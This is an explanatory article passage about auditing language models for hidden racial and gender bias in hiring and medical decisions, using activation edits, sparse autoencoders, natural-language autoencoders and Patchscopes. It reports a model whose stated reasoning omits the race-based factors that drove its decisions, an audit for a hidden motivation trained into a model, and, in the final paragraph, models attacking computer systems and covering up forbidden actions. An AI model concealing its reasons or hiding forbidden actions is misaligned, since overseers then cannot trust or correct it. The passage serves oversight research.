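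The researchers then added realistic details such as the company's name, the job's location, and a description of its culture from its public careers page. Some prompts also included an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10%. The gaps in interview rates now reached 12 percentage points. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. For GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, adding material from Meta's careers page produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the models answered only yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models were asked to reason first, but returned when they were also instructed to accept only top candidates.

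Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the gaps came from the language about diversity on Meta's page, but deleting it left gaps of similar size, and they did not establish the cause.

Removing names would not have solved the problem. In another test, the researchers added a line about membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically black colleges, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory, where most students are white. The college appears to have acted as a proxy for race, though it could also signal prestige or region.

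The models' reasoning did not disclose any of this. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviews for black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision flipped for 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them. One of these résumés described a long career in military information technology. The model criticized the formatting under both names it was given. Under the name Tamika Williams, it called the core skills transferable and recommended an interview. Under the name Todd Baker, it counted the government and military background against the candidate and rejected him.

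### Editing race and gender out of the activations

Karvonen and Marks next tried to remove the gaps by editing the activations of four open-weight models. They took the directions for race and gender from a separate set of short, artificial scenarios, so the real résumés tested whether the directions would work on unfamiliar text. At each layer, the edit has four steps:

1. *Average the activations for each group.* Call the averages $r_+$ and $r_-$, for instance for white and black candidates.
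2. *Find the direction.* Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number in the result by its standard deviation $\sigma$, so that numbers that vary a lot anyway don't dominate. Then rescale the result to length 1:

$$\tilde{d} = \frac{r_+ - r_-}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde{d}}{\lVert \tilde{d} \rVert}.$$

   The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.
3. *Find the neutral point.* Measure how far each group's average lies along $u$, and take the midpoint:

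$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\langle r_+, u\rangle + \langle r_-, u\rangle\bigr).$$

4. *Move every activation to the neutral point.* While the model reads a résumé, replace each activation $v$ by

$$v' = v - \sum_{d}\bigl(\langle v, u_d\rangle - b_d\bigr)\,u_d,$$

   where the sum covers the race direction and the gender direction.

Suppose both numbers vary equally in the invented model with averages (6, 3) and (2, 3). The direction is then (1, 0) and the neutral point is 4. Two candidates with activations (7, 5) and (1, 5) both become (4, 5), so later layers receive the same values for both. The second number, which might reflect experience, stays the same.

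A more obvious edit is to set the position along the direction to zero. This worked for two of the models, but it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. Zero may be far from any position those models normally produce, while the midpoint lies between two common ones.

The edit reduced all the gaps, including those between colleges, to less than 2.5 percentage points, and most to less than 1. Karvonen and Marks measured the edit's side effects using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the share of candidates each model accepted.

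| Model | MMLU score before | MMLU score after | Change in acceptance, short prompts | Change in acceptance, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | −1.4 points | −6.8 points |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | +1.8 | +3.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | −0.7 | +13.5 |

The researchers attribute the changes on realistic prompts mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. If a model accepts candidates of one race 12 points more often, raising the other race to the same rate adds only 6 points to the average. Closing an equally large gender gap would add at most another 6, for a total of 12. The acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit probably also changed how the model judged candidates in ways unrelated to race or gender.

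### What an intervention establishes

A successful edit is much stronger evidence than a direction alone. If the model encoded race but ignored it when deciding, moving everyone to the neutral point would leave the interview gap unchanged. When the gap nearly disappears, the decision must have depended on something that lies along the edited directions. The researchers built the directions without using colleges, yet the edit also shrank the gap between colleges. This makes prestige or region a less likely explanation.

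A direction based on names may also reflect other things the names suggest, such as social class. The edit also leaves some information about race in place, which the model might still use in untested settings, because dividing by the standard deviations turns $u$ away from the line between the two averages. An edit that disturbs the model enough could also shrink a gap by making its decisions cruder. An auditor can check for this by repeating the edit with random directions, which should leave the gap in place.

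Karvonen and Marks found the hiring bias by swapping names and counting decisions, which requires only queries, not access to the model's internals. They chose in advance to test for race and gender. Access to the activations helped them trace and repair the gap in decisions. To discover a bias that nobody suspected, an auditor would need a tool that lists what the activations contain.

### Sparse autoencoders

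A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to produce such a list. It is trained to closely reproduce an activation by combining a few items, called latents, from a very large vocabulary. Researchers label each latent by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. Ideally, each latent corresponds to a single concept, so an auditor who finds a latent for race active during a loan decision knows what to investigate.

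Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, tried this on hospital discharge summaries, using two Gemma-2 models and autoencoders with about 16,000 latents. The latents' published labels were often useless for medicine. For example, one labelled as vehicle maintenance and repairs responded to heart valve replacements. So they had a language model write new labels from clinical text.

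They then trained a simple classifier to predict from the latents whether a patient was black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The most predictive latent responded to phrases such as "African American", and by itself predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. It also responded to conditions more common among black patients, such as gestational hypertension, and to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. An auditor who had not thought to look for a link between race and crime could have found one by reading these examples.

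To test whether the latent influenced answers, Ahsan and Wallace asked the models whether each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent, then increased the latent's activity and asked again. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 points for the smaller model and 80 points for the larger. Increasing latents for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The prompt told the models to state the patient's race before answering, and after the latent was increased they usually stated that the patient was black. Their reasoning about the risk never mentioned race.

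These large effects do not isolate race, because the latent responds to gunshot wounds and altercations with the police as well as to "African American". Increasing it may therefore have added information about violence directly, and a model that does not infer violence from race could have given the same answers. Changing the patient's race in the notes and comparing the answers would avoid this problem.

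Switching the latent off had mixed results. When Ahsan and Wallace asked models to invent patients with a given condition, the models heavily overrepresented black patients. Switching the latent off reduced this bias more than instructing the models to avoid stereotypes.

| Condition | Black patients, original | With the instruction | With the latent removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
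| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

In more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from clinical notes, removing the latent did not reliably reduce bias. One latent may carry most of a crude association but only a small part of the information that a model uses in a complex case. In their work on mortgages, Tripathy and Buckmann similarly found that the average activations for the two groups clearly differed, but they could not trace the difference to specific latents with sparse autoencoders. An auditor who finds no active latent for race therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't encode race.

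Latents might also give advance warning of bias. Karvonen and Marks ranked latents by how much they affected a model's choice between yes and no on short prompts, where the decisions were fair. Models with more race or gender latents near the top of the ranking tended to show larger gaps on realistic prompts. They call this only suggestive, since they had few models and many ways to run the analysis. The approach also did not consistently predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

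The list of active latents is also hard to read. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of active latents, many of which concern syntax or particular words. In preliminary work, Anthropic's researchers averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. A language model chose the resulting list as a better description of the turn than the list made without averaging 77% of the time. But the averaged list was worse for picking out the right turn from ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95%. Averaging could lose information that a fairness auditor needs, since an applicant's name may take up only a few words of a long application.

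### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains a method that uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a text description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for reconstructions close to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the descriptions include traits of the user that the model could infer from context, such as gender and occupation.

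This could help an auditor discover that a model had inferred an applicant's sex from an anonymised résumé. In one test, an auditor had to find a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the text descriptions, and in less than 3% with other tools.

The descriptions can also be wrong. They sometimes mention details that never appeared in the original text, which a reader can check, and they may make similar errors about the model's internal reasoning, which are much harder to detect. Training directly rewards only reconstruction, not faithfulness. Stereotypes shared by both copies could also stay hidden from an auditor who reads the descriptions. If both copies associate engineers with men, the description can leave out "man" and the second copy may fill it in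 anyway, producing a good reconstruction. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods. They also note that the tool needs a lot of compute, since it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes.

### Explanations that repeat the model's own stereotypes

An older tool, Patchscopes, needs no additional training. It copies an activation from one prompt into a second prompt with a question about it, and the model's answer serves as the explanation. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, showed that the answer may reflect the model's general associations instead of the activation's contents. When they took the activation for "broccoli" from a sentence about purple broccoli and inserted it into a question about whether the colour was green or purple, the model answered "green".

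Their dataset covers colour, gender, culture and age. Each item has a noun and two possible attributes, and the first prompt always states the less expected one. The researchers tested four models with one to eight billion parameters and counted how often the explanation gave the attribute stated in the first prompt. To measure how a model's preferences affect faithfulness, they compared objects for which it strongly preferred one colour with objects for which it did not. A strong preference reduced faithfulness by 18.84% on average, with a range from 11.84% to 28.47%.

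The results for gender matter most for an audit. These are the shares of faithful explanations when the question offered both answers, before and after a correction that Gong and colleagues propose:

| Model | Original Patchscopes | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 24% | 46% |
| Llama3.2-1b | 3% | 60% |
| Llama3-8b | 0% | 54% |
| Qwen3-4b | 35% | 76% |

Suppose an application states that an engineer is a woman, and the auditor uses Patchscopes to find out whether the model has encoded this. An answer of "he" might only reflect the model's general association between engineers and men. The auditor could wrongly conclude that the model had not encoded her sex, and so it could not have biased the decision against her.

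The correction asks the same question twice, once with the copied activation and once with the plain word "broccoli". It then subtracts part of the plain answer. If $l$ is the model's score for a possible answer with the activation and $l^*$ is the score without it, the corrected score is

$$(1+\alpha)\,l - \alpha\,l^*.$$

Suppose "green" leads "purple" by 3 points with the plain word, but by only 1 with the activation. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected lead is $2 \times 1 - 3 = -1$, so the answer becomes "purple".

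This example also shows why the gains may be overstated. The correct answer in this test was always the less expected one. An activation that carried no information about colour, but lowered the model's confidence that the subject was broccoli, could also cut the lead from 3 to 1, and the correction would then produce "purple" by accident. Testing the correction on ordinary green broccoli as well would show how often this happens.

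Anthropic is nevertheless investing in tools that inspect activations, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations. Anthropic had already used its text descriptions of activations to audit two Claude models before their release, but in May 2026 it considered the method impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. Lindsey describes misbehaviour including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. A tool that helps detect these could still miss a preference that shifts loan approvals by three or four points.
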